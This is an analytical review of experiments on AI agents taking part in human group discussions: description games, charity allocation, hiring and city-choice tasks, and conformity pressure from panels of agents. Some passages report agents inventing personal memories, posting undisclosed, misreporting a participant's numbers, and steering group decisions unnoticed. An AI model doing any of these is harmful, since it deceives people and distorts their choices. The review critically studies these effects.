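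The students thought the agents influenced them less than their human peers did. On a four-point scale, they rated their peers' influence at 3.18 and the three agents' at 2.71 to 2.78. They also complained that the agents agreed with nearly everything. But one student said the care-ethics agent brought up marginalised people so consistently that the student began to wonder, while looking for solutions, whether that agent would be satisfied with the answer.

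### A description game with 24 players

Chen and colleagues' description game is the most direct test of what consistent agents do to a group. Each session had 24 players, all looking at the same tangram, a figure made of flat geometric pieces. In each of the 40 rounds, players wrote one sentence about the figure, then saw a random partner's sentence and a score for how similar the two were. Human players earned more money for higher scores and knew that some players might be AI, but not which ones or how many.

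Chen and colleagues ran one group at each of five proportions of agents. Agreement is the average similarity between the players' final sentences.

| Agents' share | People | Agents | Final agreement | Change from people only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 | 0 | 0.695 | – |
| 12.5% | 21 | 3 | 0.751 | +8.0% |
| 33.3% | 16 | 8 | 0.534 | −23.1% |
| 50% | 12 | 12 | 0.594 | −14.5% |
| 75% | 6 | 18 | 0.725 | +4.3% |

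Three agents seem to have helped the group agree. They moved further toward the people's way of describing the figure than the people moved toward theirs, though with only three agents this could be chance. With eight agents, people moved more than the agents did, but their descriptions didn't converge, and the group ended with less agreement than people reached on their own. With 18 agents, agreement recovered, but around the agents' way of describing the figure.

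In the group with three agents, people and agents settled on words like "rabbit" and "sit" to describe the figure. In the group with 18, the common words were "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical". Chen and colleagues had a language model rate how far each description likened the figure to something real, and the average fell from 0.80 in the first group to 0.05 in the second. They argue that a list of parts is harder to remember and pass on than an image of a sitting rabbit, which seems right. Although the six people in the second group had helped to write its final description, they agreed with it less than the people in the first group agreed with theirs.

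The main weakness is that each row of the table is a single group. The statistical tests compare players within these groups, so they can't show whether another 24 players would have done the same. One person who writes "rabbit" early and meets the right partners might change the whole session, so the dip in the middle could be partly luck. The result at 75% is easier to believe but less surprising, because 18 people who all began with triangles would probably have pulled the other six along too.

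These percentages are not reliable limits for a real chat. In a small group, even one agent is a large share. One agent with three people makes up 25% of the group, the library's three agents with five trustees make up 37.5%, and the six hats with three people make up 67%. Chen and colleagues used one family of models and warn that the boundaries may differ for others.

### Whose words and whose ideas

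To find out who had shaped the final descriptions, Chen and colleagues traced the words back to their origins. The software listed every word that appeared in each of the last five rounds, found the round in which it first came up, and counted how often agents and people used it in the three rounds from then on. It then adjusted for the number of players on each side:

score = (agents' uses ÷ agents' share) / (agents' uses ÷ agents' share + people's uses ÷ people's share)

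Suppose a group has eight agents and 16 people, and in those three rounds the agents use "triangle" six times and the people use it four times. Dividing each count by that side's share of the group gives 18 for the agents (6 ÷ ⅓) and 6 for the people (4 ÷ ⅔), so the word scores 18/24, or 75%. A score of 50% would mean that agents and people used the word in proportion to their numbers. The agents' lexical contribution is the average score over all the lasting words, with common words counting for more.

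When agents made up a third of the players, their lexical contribution was 60.7%. This figure is adjusted for group size, and it means that the average agent did roughly one and a half times as much as the average person to establish the final words. Chen and colleagues describe it as the agents' share of those words, but without the adjustment that share would be about 44%, which is still a lot for a third of the players.

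The conceptual contribution is calculated the same way as the lexical contribution, but with ideas instead of words. Software groups descriptions by the objects, properties and relations they mention, so two differently worded sentences about a sitting rabbit can count as one idea. The conceptual-lexical ratio is the conceptual contribution divided by the lexical contribution.

When agents made up a third of the players, the ratio was 0.599, which implies a conceptual contribution of about 36%. The agents had an outsized effect on the wording, but people still supplied more than their share of the ideas. The ratio rose to 1.24 when agents made up half the group and 1.27 when they made up three quarters. At three quarters, the agents' conceptual contribution was 100%, so the final descriptions no longer contained any human ideas.

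### Agents that won't budge

In the test most relevant to role agents, Chen and colleagues changed the prompt instead of the number of agents. They ran two more groups of 16 people and eight agents, adding a paragraph to the agents' instructions. In one group, they told agents to strongly prefer a stable style and to avoid a partner's expressions unless these matched the agent's own reading of the image. In the other, they told agents to reuse or imitate their partner's phrasing.

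Prompting agents to hold firm more than doubled the ratio, to 1.304, and cut agreement by 9.6%. Prompting them to go along with their partners lowered the ratio to 0.342 and made no clear difference to agreement. One paragraph in a prompt changed the ratio about as much as raising the agents' share from a third to three quarters.

The ratio may exaggerate the effect, though. A word or idea counts as part of the final consensus if it appears in each of the last five rounds, no matter who uses it. Eight agents told to repeat themselves will therefore keep their own ideas in the consensus even if no person adopts them. The fall in agreement fits this explanation, because it suggests many people weren't following the agents. A better measure would count only what people wrote in the final rounds.

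The model also mattered. When Chen and colleagues replaced the agents' model with a smaller one from the same family, agreement rose from 0.534 to 0.725 and the ratio fell to 0.462. They attributed this to the smaller model's failure to describe the figure consistently from round to round. If so, agents' tendency to lose their role partly protects people from domination, and models that keep to their roles better could dominate more.

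Research on a related task, the naming game, also suggests that participants who never change their position can strongly influence a group. Players meet in pairs and try to use the same name for an object. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) describes the simplest version, in which both players keep only the speaker's name for the object if the listener already knows it. Otherwise, the listener adds it to their list. A small group that never switches names can eventually convert everyone else. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cites experiments that found such tipping points among people and, more recently, among language-model agents.

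*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports a run with agents only in which six stubborn agents in a population of 24 overturned an established name within 162 interactions. The share of stubborn agents needed varied widely by model. It was 20% for two models and 30% or more for five, and with two others the stubborn agents did not succeed at any share tested.

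A role prompt puts an agent in a similar position. The black hat agent still looks for drawbacks in the last minute, when the people may have changed their minds or just want to finish. But a role fixes the kind of point an agent makes, not its wording, so the black hat can raise a different drawback each time. Chen and colleagues' eight agents also shared one instruction, which makes them more like eight risk agents than six different hats. The hats share the underlying model, and perhaps the phrases it uses most often.

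These games also differ from a debate because agreement is their whole point. "Rabbit" and "triangles" are equally good answers as long as both players give the same one, so giving way to a stubborn partner is a good strategy. Trustees deciding about Sunday opening care which answer they reach. They can ask the risk agent for its evidence, find it weak and vote the other way. They also all read the same chat, so one trustee's reply to the agent reaches everybody. In a debate, an agent that keeps repeating itself may just annoy people.

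Parts of a debate work like a naming game, however. A group needs names for its options and problems, and people seldom argue about names. If the risk agent writes "volunteer burnout" whenever someone mentions the rota, the trustees may soon be discussing burnout, which is a different problem from an empty slot on a Sunday afternoon. The film discussion is even more like the game, because three people who want to go out together would mostly rather agree on a decent film than hold out for the best one. A persistent agent could therefore have more influence there than in the library discussion.

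### Agents that broadened what people wrote

Agents can also lead people to say more. In *AI-human hybrid conversations*, Chakraborty, You and Banerjee (2026) invited 221 undergraduates to discuss Thanksgiving memories and traditions on a forum over four days in November 2026. Three threads had only people, three also had generic agents, and three also had persona agents. Each persona had an age group, a gender and a writing style based on those of real Reddit users. After every two human comments in a thread with agents, the software picked one of four agents at random and gave it a chance to post.

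The consent form told everyone that AI might take part, but the agents' posts were not labeled. People were poor at detecting them. In the human-only threads, 61% of people thought that someone was an AI, about the same share as in the threads with agents.

| | People only | Generic agents | Persona agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity between people's posts | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| People whose posts got no reply | 63% | 27% | 21% |
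| Replies to another person, per participant | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Replies to an agent, per participant | – | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Agents' posts with a question | – | 68% | 54% |
| Agents' posts in the first person | – | 7% | 94% |
| "Felt heard", from 1 to 7 | 4.5 | 5.1 | 4.5 |

Lower similarity means people wrote about a wider range of things. People in the human-only threads kept returning to football and Friendsgiving, while those in the threads with agents also brought up games, films and other holidays. The agents wrote about a third of the posts in their threads without crowding anyone out, since people wrote roughly two comments each with or without agents.

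This doesn't contradict Chen and colleagues, because nobody in the Thanksgiving threads had to agree on anything. An agent that brought up a new subject added variety, and people could ignore it without consequence. In the description game, everyone was trying to arrive at the same sentence, so a new phrase competed with the old ones. A group that has to make a decision probably does both, first collecting ideas and then narrowing them down. Agents may help with the collecting and then hinder the narrowing, much as the green hat did.

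The evidence for broadening is also thin. Each condition had three threads, the similarity scores cover only the first 15 human posts in each, and Chakraborty and colleagues report no significance test for the difference. A few early posts can set the course of a thread. About a third of people's posts were replies in the threads with agents, compared with a quarter in the threads without them. One agent asked a student whose dog had eaten the Thanksgiving meal whether enough was left to save the dinner. An answer to that question will differ from other people's stories about football, even if the student has no wider range of ideas than before.

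Generic and persona agents broadened people's posts about equally, but they differed in how they affected who talked to whom. Generic agents asked more questions and drew more replies, and people replied to each other about a quarter less often than in the human-only threads. That resembles what the ethics students described, though here people also felt more heard. With persona agents, people replied to each other as often as they did without any agents.

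The persona agents managed this partly by inventing personal experiences. They have no Thanksgiving memories, yet nearly all of their posts used "I" or "my". This does little harm in a chat about holidays, but personal experience counts as evidence when people have to decide something. A "volunteer" agent that described its exhausting Sundays at another library would give the trustees a false reason to vote no.

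In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025) tested something closer to a role agent, with far more people. Their bot's only job was to supply missing arguments. Groups of four or five spent ten minutes discussing whether to use AI in health care. After two, five and eight minutes, a model compared the chat with a list of arguments gathered from 66 experts, and the bot posted one that nobody in the group had made.

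In the first experiment, with 1,786 people, groups with the bot made an average of 16.2 distinct arguments, compared with 14.7 in groups without it. In the second, with 2,611 people, the effect was smaller and clear only when the bot appeared as a moderator. Vuk and colleagues also counted arguments people made in response to the bot, so some of the gain may come from people taking up its points rather than thinking of new ones.

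Vuk and colleagues found that the bot had no measurable effect on how evenly people shared the talk, whether they looked at the number or the length of comments. But in the second experiment, people in groups with the bot gave lower ratings when asked whether everyone had a balanced opportunity to contribute. This held whether the bot appeared as a moderator or a participant, and with or without an AI label. The first experiment found no such drop, so the effect may not be reliable. If it is real, three short messages from a bot in ten minutes can make people feel that they have less room to speak.

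## When agents change what a group decides

An agent that writes very little can still change the outcome, for example by repeating one person's proposal just before a vote. Agents redirect a group when they change its topic, options or decision. The best evidence on redirection comes from the charity experiments by Parisi and colleagues, because their participants were dividing real money.

### Nine charities and $7,200

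Parisi and colleagues ran two studies in November 2025 with 879 people in groups of three. In each of three rounds, each member privately divided a budget among three charities, chatted with the group for five minutes, and then privately divided the budget again. Nine charities shared $7,200, and participants knew that groups whose members agreed more closely would have more say in the final split.

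The 204 people in the model comparison had a different facilitator each round, running on GPT-5 mini, Claude 4.5 Haiku or Gemini 2.5 Flash. All three models had the same one-sentence prompt, to help the group explore its options and move toward an exact split. The other 675 people, in the prompt comparison, had no facilitator in one round and Gemini in the other two, with a different prompt each time. One prompt instructed Gemini to summarize people's views and make light suggestions about process, without proposing any numbers. The other, the "principles" prompt, listed six ways a discussion can go wrong and what to do about each.

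| Problem | Sign | What the facilitator should do | Times found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature consensus | Quick agreement without reasons | Ask for a reason, check the agreement or invite an alternative | 636 |
| Self-contained reasoning | People give reasons but don't respond to each other | Invite them to react to each other's ideas | 380 |
| Uneven participation | One or two people dominate | Wait, then make room for the quiet member | 277 |
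| Stuck on two options | The group treats two splits as the only choices | Point out the splits in between | 253 |
| Low engagement | One-word answers | Ask for brief reasons or values | 84 |
| Drifting off topic | Side chat | Let small tangents go, then return to the decision | 52 |

The model checked the chat about once per human message. Each time, it identified the most prominent problem, if any, chose a remedy, and decided whether to post. It was instructed to stay silent if unsure. It found a problem in 56% of its checks but posted only about four messages per chat, so it stayed silent after roughly half of the problems it found.

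The most common diagnosis was that people had agreed too quickly, which is unsurprising because the task rewards agreement. The facilitator was instructed not to lead, persuade or introduce ideas, but a facilitator can still reopen an agreement by questioning it. The six-hat agents also reopened one when their late suggestions split a group that had already chosen a film.

### Which charities gained and lost

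The facilitators didn't significantly raise agreement. On a scale from 0 to 100, discussion raised the average agreement score by 28.9 points with no facilitator, 31.8 with the summarizing prompt and 26.4 with the principles prompt. Parisi and colleagues call the effects of facilitation "consistently positive", but the gain with the principles prompt was smaller than the gain with no facilitator. There was little room for improvement, since at least half of the unfacilitated chats ended with a perfect score.

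The Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less of the budget with the principles prompt than with no facilitator, and 3.8 points less with the summarizing prompt. Three charities shared each budget, so 5.5 points is about a sixth of the average share. If every group had counted equally, the two shifts together would have reduced the fund's donation by about $65, out of the $6,281 donated in the prompt comparison. The fund received $712 from that study.

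The International Fund for Animal Welfare received more with Gemini in the model comparison than in human-only groups in the other study. This is weaker evidence because the model comparison had no human-only groups, so the baseline comes from different participants.

Parisi and colleagues designed their studies to test agreement, and they describe their analysis of individual charities as exploratory. With nine charities and two prompts, they made 18 comparisons, of which about one would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. The results for the Global Fund for Women were much stronger (p < 0.001) and would survive a correction for the number of comparisons. But if the analysis treated each person's allocation as independent, it overstated the certainty, because three people had just agreed on each split. The shift is probably real, but researchers should predict it in advance and test it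 in a new study before anyone relies on its size.

### How a neutral facilitator might move money

Parisi and colleagues suggest that the facilitators changed how groups divided the money by restating people's proposals, which made unusual splits seem more legitimate and gave the group a number to start from. In one transcript, the options were two animal charities and one that houses orphans. A participant called Bear first gave the orphans 20%, while one called Alligator gave them nothing but was willing to change. Gemini repeated both splits, and Bear offered to match Alligator's. Gemini then formally proposed that split and asked if anyone wanted to argue for a "smaller symbolic percentage" for the orphans, wording that implied any money for them would be a mere gesture. When Gemini asked each person to confirm, everyone agreed.

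In a chat without a facilitator, another participant wanted to give the Global Fund for Women nothing, and the other two persuaded that person to agree to 20%. These are hand-picked examples, and the Gemini group preferred animals from the start, so they illustrate the explanation but don't test it.

The explanation also has gaps. Restating might make groups more likely to keep unusual proposals, but that would lower one charity's average only if most of the unusual proposals for it were low. The summarizing facilitator, whose whole job was to restate, moved the Global Fund for Women's average less than the principles facilitator did, though that difference could be due to chance.

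An agent's plain mistakes can also shift money. In another chat, GPT-5 mini, acting as facilitator, offered three ready-made splits among a rainforest charity, a children's charity and aid for Sudan, then averaged people's replies. A participant, Swan, wrote "40-40-20" and explained that the 20 was for the rainforest, but the facilitator counted it as 40. It also replaced one member's own numbers with an earlier average that the member had accepted, so its own output fed into its next proposal. Its final proposal gave 21% to the rainforest, 34% to the children and 45% to Sudan, when the correct average was 14%, 34% and 52%. Time ran out four seconds after that proposal, before anyone could accept or object.

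Liu and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the charity experiments, later studied a facilitator with learned rules. The final rules favour questions over numerical templates because a template could anchor the group's decision.

A related bias appears in the Habermas Machine, a system that drafts a shared statement from people's written opinions. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), its first drafts weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers. When it revised the drafts in response to people's critiques, it tended to give minority views too much weight. People liked the revised statements more, so some groups might accept the extra weight, but they would need to know about it.

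### Feeling included

Participants in the prompt comparison preferred having a facilitator, and those who said the outcome mattered to them were especially unlikely to prefer having none. Many of those who favoured a facilitator said it had made the discussion more inclusive. But messages were spread about as unevenly among the three members with a facilitator as without one, and people wrote slightly fewer of them, 14 per chat instead of 15.

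Parisi and colleagues call this an illusion of inclusion. The evidence for this feeling of inclusion comes from people's written explanations. The ratings don't show it, since people asked whether they felt heard and understood gave an average of 4.4 out of 5 with either facilitator and 4.5 with none. Parisi and colleagues also write that people trusted the process more under the conditions that shifted money, but they list no survey question about trust.

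"Illusion" may also be a little harsh, because a quiet member whose view appears in a summary has arguably had more of a say, even without posting more. But people's approval of a facilitator doesn't protect against redirection, since they can't rate it lower for a change they can't see.

### From one facilitator to several role agents

Each of these facilitators worked alone and had no assigned stance. The charity experiments suggest that an agent told to stay neutral can still influence a group's decision, but they don't show that six agents with stances would steer groups even more. In a system like PTFA, the finding about neutral agents applies most directly to the blue hat.

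Role agents may well influence a group's decision more than these facilitators did, because they add risks and ideas of their own, while the facilitators mostly worked with what people had already said. But people may be warier of an agent with a labelled stance, and the effects of opposing roles may partly cancel out. The charity experiments therefore don't show whether six role agents would move more money than one facilitator, or in which direction.

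Two studies use set-ups closer to role agents. In *Understanding LLM Intervention Explanations in Multi-Party Human–Robot Interaction* (Spitale, Nigro and Cross, 2026), 24 groups of two or three students divided the rooms and rent of a shared flat with two robots present. Both robots pushed for agreement in some groups, while in others one of them challenged proposals instead. At each turn, a single language model decided whether a robot should speak and which one, and gave a reason.

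The most common of the model's 610 stated reasons, given 106 times, was to propose a final solution and wrap up. When the robots had different roles, the model chose the one that pushed for agreement 158 times and the challenger only 83 times, so balanced roles didn't produce a balanced discussion. Spitale and colleagues describe the model as mostly a facilitator rather than a contributor to the decision, which seems generous given how often its stated reason was to propose a final solution. Their analysis covers the model's stated reasons, which may not be its real ones, and doesn't test whether the robots changed who got which room.

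In *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, Yan, Han and colleagues (2025) put 905 people into groups of three, some of which included one or two undisclosed AI teammates with a fixed supportive or contrarian style. Supportive agents raised ratings of discussion quality, and contrarian agents lowered them. A worse discussion may well lead to a different decision, but these ratings can't show what that decision would be.

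### More facts without better choices

A charity split has no right answer, so nobody can score the shift away from the Global Fund for Women as a success or a failure. Hidden-profile tasks can be scored because they have a best option. Researchers divide the facts among the group members so that this option looks mediocre to most or all of them, and the group can identify it only by pooling what they know.

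In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2026), Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues had 281 groups of five choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. Together, the 30 facts about the cities favoured Eldoron, but each person saw only about half, and the facts each person saw favoured Myloria. Groups had ten minutes and worked under one of four conditions: no help, a single written reminder to share information, a human participant acting as facilitator, or GPT-4o posting every 90 seconds as facilitator. Both kinds of facilitator had the same main instructions, to hear from everyone and keep track of pros and cons, and neither knew any of the facts.

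Groups with GPT-4o brought out 2.9 more facts than groups with no help. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61% of the GPT-4o groups, compared with 39% of the groups with no help. One likely reason is that GPT-4o addressed particular people in 68% of its messages, while human facilitators did so in 25% of theirs.

But only 23% of the GPT-4o groups chose Eldoron, compared with 31% of groups with no help, 21% with the reminder and 30% with a human facilitator. These differences could easily be due to chance. With 70 groups in each condition, the results are consistent with GPT-4o doing anything from lowering the share that chose Eldoron by about 23 percentage points to raising it by about 6, compared with no help. So a small benefit is possible, but a large one is unlikely.

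The extra facts hardly changed the balance of the evidence. If each group had added up the good and bad points it mentioned, 63% of the GPT-4o groups would have chosen Eldoron, compared with 60% of the groups with no help. Most groups that mentioned enough evidence to favor Eldoron chose another city. Alsobay and colleagues found that choices were more closely linked to the facts about Myloria, perhaps because all five members had initially thought it was the best city.

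### A facilitator that improved the choice

*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) got a much better result on a similar task, in which 138 groups of three chose among candidates for a university job. After new messages arrived, GPT-5 scored three possible interventions from 0 to 100 for how helpful each would be at that moment: summarizing the discussion, encouraging a quiet member, or arguing against an emerging consensus. If the highest score was above 70, GPT-5 wrote a message for that intervention. In some groups everyone saw the same messages, while in others each member had a private facilitator.

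All three members chose the right candidate in 26 of 46 groups with a shared facilitator, 26 of 46 with private facilitators and 15 of 46 with none.

| | Alsobay and colleagues | Córdova and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Members' first impressions | Information favoured the same wrong city for everyone | Information favoured a different candidate for each member, including the right one |
| How to identify the best option | Weigh up good and bad facts | Count the "exceptional" ratings |
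| What the facilitator knew | None of the facts | Which attributes members had information on, but not the ratings |
| When it posted | Every 90 seconds, or when asked | When an intervention scored above 70 |
| What counted as success | A majority reported choosing the best city | All three voted for the best candidate |
| Success with no facilitator | 31% | 32.6% |
| Success with a model facilitating | 23% | 56.5% |

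Córdova and colleagues suggest that the design of their interventions may explain the improvement, which is plausible, but the task also gave their facilitator several advantages. One member of each group started with information that favoured the right candidate, so the group had to resolve a disagreement rather than uncover a shared mistake. Participants also knew that the right candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings. The facilitator's prompt included a sample summary that counted these ratings for each candidate, so the facilitator could keep a running count as facts came out.

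The shared facilitator's prompt also listed which member had information on which attributes, so if nobody had mentioned teaching, the facilitator could ask a member who had information on it. A role agent in an ordinary meeting rarely has a list like that.

The way success was measured may also have contributed to the gain. A group succeeded only if all three votes were for the right candidate, and facilitated groups were much more likely to vote unanimously for a candidate, right or wrong. Some of the gain could come from persuading the last holdout in groups where two people already had the right answer. Persuading a holdout is still useful to a hiring committee, but it doesn't mean the group discovered a better candidate.

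The two experiments also used different models and group sizes, so they can't show which difference mattered most. Together they suggest that a facilitator helps when it can draw out the missing facts and show people how to combine them. This is easier when the answer is a count than when five trustees have to weigh the strain on volunteers against the benefit of a busier library.

### When a different decision is a better one

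A facilitator can steer a group toward the right choice. In Córdova and colleagues' experiment, groups with private facilitators mentioned an average of 1.9 of the facts about the right candidate that only one member knew. Groups without facilitators mentioned 1.7, a difference that could be chance, but the groups with private facilitators chose the right candidate far more often. If the groups discussed much the same facts, most of the gain came from how the facilitators got people to use them. That fits the definition of redirection, and few people would object to it. Groups with a shared facilitator mentioned 2.3 of those facts, so better information probably accounts for part of their gain.

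Córdova and colleagues leave open whether their facilitator would help where there is no correct answer. The charity experiments show why that's hard to test. A final split close to the members' earlier private choices isn't necessarily good, because a discussion is supposed to change minds. Agreement and satisfaction aren't reliable measures either, because members can all agree on a split, and be satisfied with it, when it came from a facilitator's arithmetic error.

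It would be more useful to check whether the decision lasts once the agents are gone. Researchers could ask the library's trustees to vote again in private a few days later, with a plain list of the arguments and no agents present. Trustees who turned down Sunday opening because of a gap in their insurance would probably do so again, while those swayed only by a last-minute post might not. If the result is the same, the decision could still be wrong, but it would no longer depend on when an agent posted.

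## When several agents press people to agree

A trustee may vote with the agents while still thinking they are wrong, because being the only one to disagree is uncomfortable. Several agents might create that discomfort even if they make only the arguments a single agent would have made. To test this, researchers have to keep the arguments the same and change only the number of agents presenting them.

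### The same arguments from more agents

Song and colleagues used a similar design. They had 94 people discuss whether self-driving cars should be allowed on roads and whether violent video games promote violence in young people. (The paper also gives the number as 93, but 104 recruits minus ten exclusions is 94.) Each person chatted with one, three or five agents and knew the agents were AI. A separate host agent introduced the topics and asked for opinions. The other agents agreed with the person on one topic and disagreed on the other.

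The researchers wrote the agents' arguments in advance. Either one agent presented them all, or three or five agents took turns presenting them in the same order. GPT-4 added only short replies, such as an acknowledgement and a follow-up question. People in all three conditions therefore saw the same arguments, so a difference in opinion between conditions afterwards would count as steering. The match wasn't perfect, because agents in the larger groups sometimes endorsed one another with lines like "I couldn't agree with Cody more".

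Participants rated their opinions from 1 to 6 before and after the chats. When the agents disagreed with them, people moved an average of 0.51 points toward the agents' position if there were three agents, and 0.16 points away from it if there was one.

| | One agent | Three agents | Five agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift toward agents that disagreed | −0.16 | 0.51 | Not significantly different from one agent |
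| People who said an opposing agent had changed their opinion at least somewhat | 18% | 29% | 37% |
| People who found the opposing arguments convincing | 32% | 27% | 37% |
| People who said they felt pressure to agree | 3% | 12% | 20% |

The gap between one agent and three was about 13% of the length of the scale, and about a quarter of that gap came from people moving away from the single agent's position. The number of agents made a difference when people discussed video games, but had no detectable effect when they discussed self-driving cars.

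The percentages for pressure come from an open question and represent one, four and six people, so the rise is only suggestive. The survey ratings are stronger evidence. On the seven-point pressure scale, people with five agents averaged 3.8 on cars and 3.7 on video games, compared with 3.1 and 2.9 for people with one agent. These differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but even the higher averages are slightly below the middle of the scale.

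Age may explain part of the difference in pressure. The people with five agents were 32 on average, about seven years younger than the others, and the younger people among them reported more pressure. On self-driving cars, their pressure ratings fell by about 0.035 points per year of age. If the same trend held across groups, age would account for about a third of the gap between one agent and five. Song and colleagues found no such trend among people with one or three agents, so age's share could well be smaller.

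### Why five agents may not beat three

Five agents seem to have put more pressure on people than one agent did, but not to have changed their opinions more. Song and colleagues explain this by psychological reactance, the tendency to resist persuasion when it seems to threaten one's freedom to choose. People may see agreement among three agents as a consensus worth considering, but feel that five agents are demanding that they agree. Some would then keep their own view, or move further from the agents' view, to show that the choice is still theirs.

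This is plausible, but the study didn't measure reactance, and Song and colleagues say that future studies should. The groups had only about 30 people each, and individual shifts varied widely, so the true effect of five agents could be much the same as that of three. That would fit Asch's finding that adding opponents beyond three made little difference, and it would be a simpler pattern than a backlash. More people also reported some change of opinion with five agents than with three, which doesn't suggest a backlash.

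Another experiment provides some evidence of reactance. In *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives* (Lee and Lee, 2026), 127 people in Britain and the United States chatted with three GPT-4o agents. For some people, all three agents opposed their view throughout. For others, one agent opposed it and two supported it. In the last condition, the chat began with one opponent and two supporters, and then the supporters changed sides one after the other.

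*Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026), a shorter paper on the same experiment, analysed what people wrote afterwards. When agents sounded repetitive, unresponsive or scripted, people often concluded that the agents were coordinating to pressure them, and became more attached to their original view. This happened with three agents, so how agents talk may matter as much as how many there are. People's explanations of their own behaviour aren't always reliable, but these explanations describe the reaction that Song and colleagues had only inferred.

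### Agents that take the person's side

Several agents may also push people further in a direction they already favour. Song and colleagues measured polarisation as the distance between a person's opinion and the middle of the scale, 3.5. When the agents agreed with people, polarisation increased by 0.58 points with five agents, 0.13 with three and 0.25 with one. Only the difference between five agents and three was statistically significant.

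Song and colleagues suggest that agents who agree with someone don't threaten that person's freedom, so adding more of them strengthens the person's view without causing reactance. If so, three agents should have strengthened it more than one did, but on average they strengthened it less.

The polarisation result also needs to be replicated before designers rely on it because it doesn't fit another result in the paper. When someone who already supports self-driving cars moves toward agents who also support them, that person moves away from the middle, unless they cross it. The measures of polarisation and of movement toward the agents should therefore give nearly the same result. Yet the number of agents had no significant effect on movement toward agents who agreed (p = 0.54), and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

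People also reported more pressure from five agents than from one when the agents were on their side, which is odd, since they had nothing to give in to. (The paper prints identical averages for agents who agreed and agents who disagreed. They don't add up to the averages by topic, so at least one pair is probably a mistake.)

### What the host said

Some of the pressure came from the host rather than the agents who were arguing. One person in a chat with three agents recalled the host saying that Bella, Cody and Nathan all agreed, which "for a split second made me feel like an outsider." Another said the host had stressed that the agents agreed, which made the person feel "kind of the odd one out." Someone in a chat with five agents said it felt like being excluded from a school clique, "kinda like mean girls but with AI." Nearly all such comments were about chats in which the agents disagreed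 with the person.

The host's remark was accurate, and summing up who thinks what is a normal part of facilitation. But it also presented three separate messages as a group position and made it obvious who didn't share it. Since a host can't say this about a single agent, part of the difference between one agent and several could be due to the host's remark. Song and colleagues didn't run a version without it.

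In a system with role agents, the facilitating agent would probably make such remarks. Suppose two of the library's five trustees want to try opening on Sundays, and the ideas agent has also spoken in favour. If the process agent announced that three participants supported the trial and three did not, it would make a minority of the board look like half of it.

### Advice from panels of AIs

Questions about self-driving cars have no agreed correct answer, so Song and colleagues couldn't tell whether people were right to change their minds. Tsuchiya and Baba, in *More Isn't Always Better*, chose tasks with correct answers. They recruited 348 people through a Japanese crowdsourcing site and gave each person 50 cases from one of three tasks: predicting whether a person in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone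 at a speed-dating event would want to see their partner again.

For each case, people made a prediction, read advice from one, three or five AIs, and then made a final prediction. Each AI was a decision tree, a simple program that reaches a prediction through a series of questions about the data. GPT-4o wrote a short explanation of each prediction based on the three details that had influenced it most. The AIs couldn't answer questions or respond to each other. Each AI was right in 35 of the 50 cases (70%), while people's first predictions were right 64% of the time.

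Three advisers improved accuracy over one in two of the three tasks. Average accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7% in the income task, and median accuracy rose from 64% to 68% in the dating task. These gains amount to one or two more correct answers out of 50. The number of advisers made no significant difference to predictions about reoffending, and five advisers were not significantly better than one in any task.

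Five advisers could in principle have helped a lot. If each is right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority of three is right 78% of the time and the majority of five 84%. But the trees for each task learned from the same 500 cases, so they probably shared many mistakes. Also, when five advisers split three to two, reading their advice didn't significantly improve people's accuracy. Tsuchiya and Baba suggest that the near-even split confused them.

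### Unanimity and a single dissent

Unanimous advisers could make people abandon a correct answer. In the income task, when all three advisers gave the same wrong answer, people who had started with the right answer kept it 21% of the time. When one of the three dissented, they kept it 60% of the time. The table shows the same comparison for all three tasks, and how often people corrected a wrong answer when most of the advisers were right.

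| Task, with three advisers | Kept a correct answer, unanimous advisers | Kept a correct answer, one dissent | Corrected a wrong answer, unanimous advisers | Corrected a wrong answer, one dissent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% | 90% | 46% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% | 54% | 31% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% | 59% | 37% |

Dissent within a panel made people more likely to keep their first answer whether it was right or wrong, so it protected them from bad advice but also led them to ignore good advice. Unanimous panels were usually right, so following them was reasonable. In the income task, when a person's first answer differed from the panel's, the final answer was right 57% of the time with a unanimous panel and 51% with a divided one. In the other two tasks, the difference could be due to chance.

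Dissents occurred whenever the trees disagreed, and the researchers didn't assign them at random. Disagreement was probably more common on difficult cases, which people may have treated differently for reasons other than the dissent.

Each question also had only two possible answers, so when two of the three advisers disagreed with someone, a dissenting third had to agree with that person. The dissenter therefore gave the person an ally and also meant one fewer opponent. This design can't show whether a dissenter who disagrees with everybody would help, as one did in Asch's experiment.

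With five advisers, the evidence that a single dissent helps people keep correct answers is weaker. In the income task, people kept their correct answer 20% of the time against a unanimous panel and 51% of the time when one adviser dissented, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. In the reoffending task, the rate fell slightly, from 58% to 50%. A dissent did make people less likely to switch to the majority's answer, right or wrong, in two tasks. The switching rate fell from 67% to 38% in the reoffending task and from 65% to 42% in the dating task.

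People reported feeling little pressure. When asked whether the AI had been pushy or put pressure on them, they gave average ratings of 1.1 to 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6, with no significant difference between one adviser and five. A designer who relied on these ratings alone would not see that unanimous advice often led people to give up correct answers. But people rated all 50 cases together, so the ratings might have missed pressure that arose only when the advisers were unanimous.

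### Faces and names

Designers often give agents names and faces. Tsuchiya and Baba tested whether a panel of human-like agents exerts more pressure by giving 88 of their participants advice from three AIs with photographs, names and a conversational style. In a separate test with 61 people, these features made the advisers seem much more human. For example, the average rating for having a personality rose from 1.4 to 4.1 out of 6.

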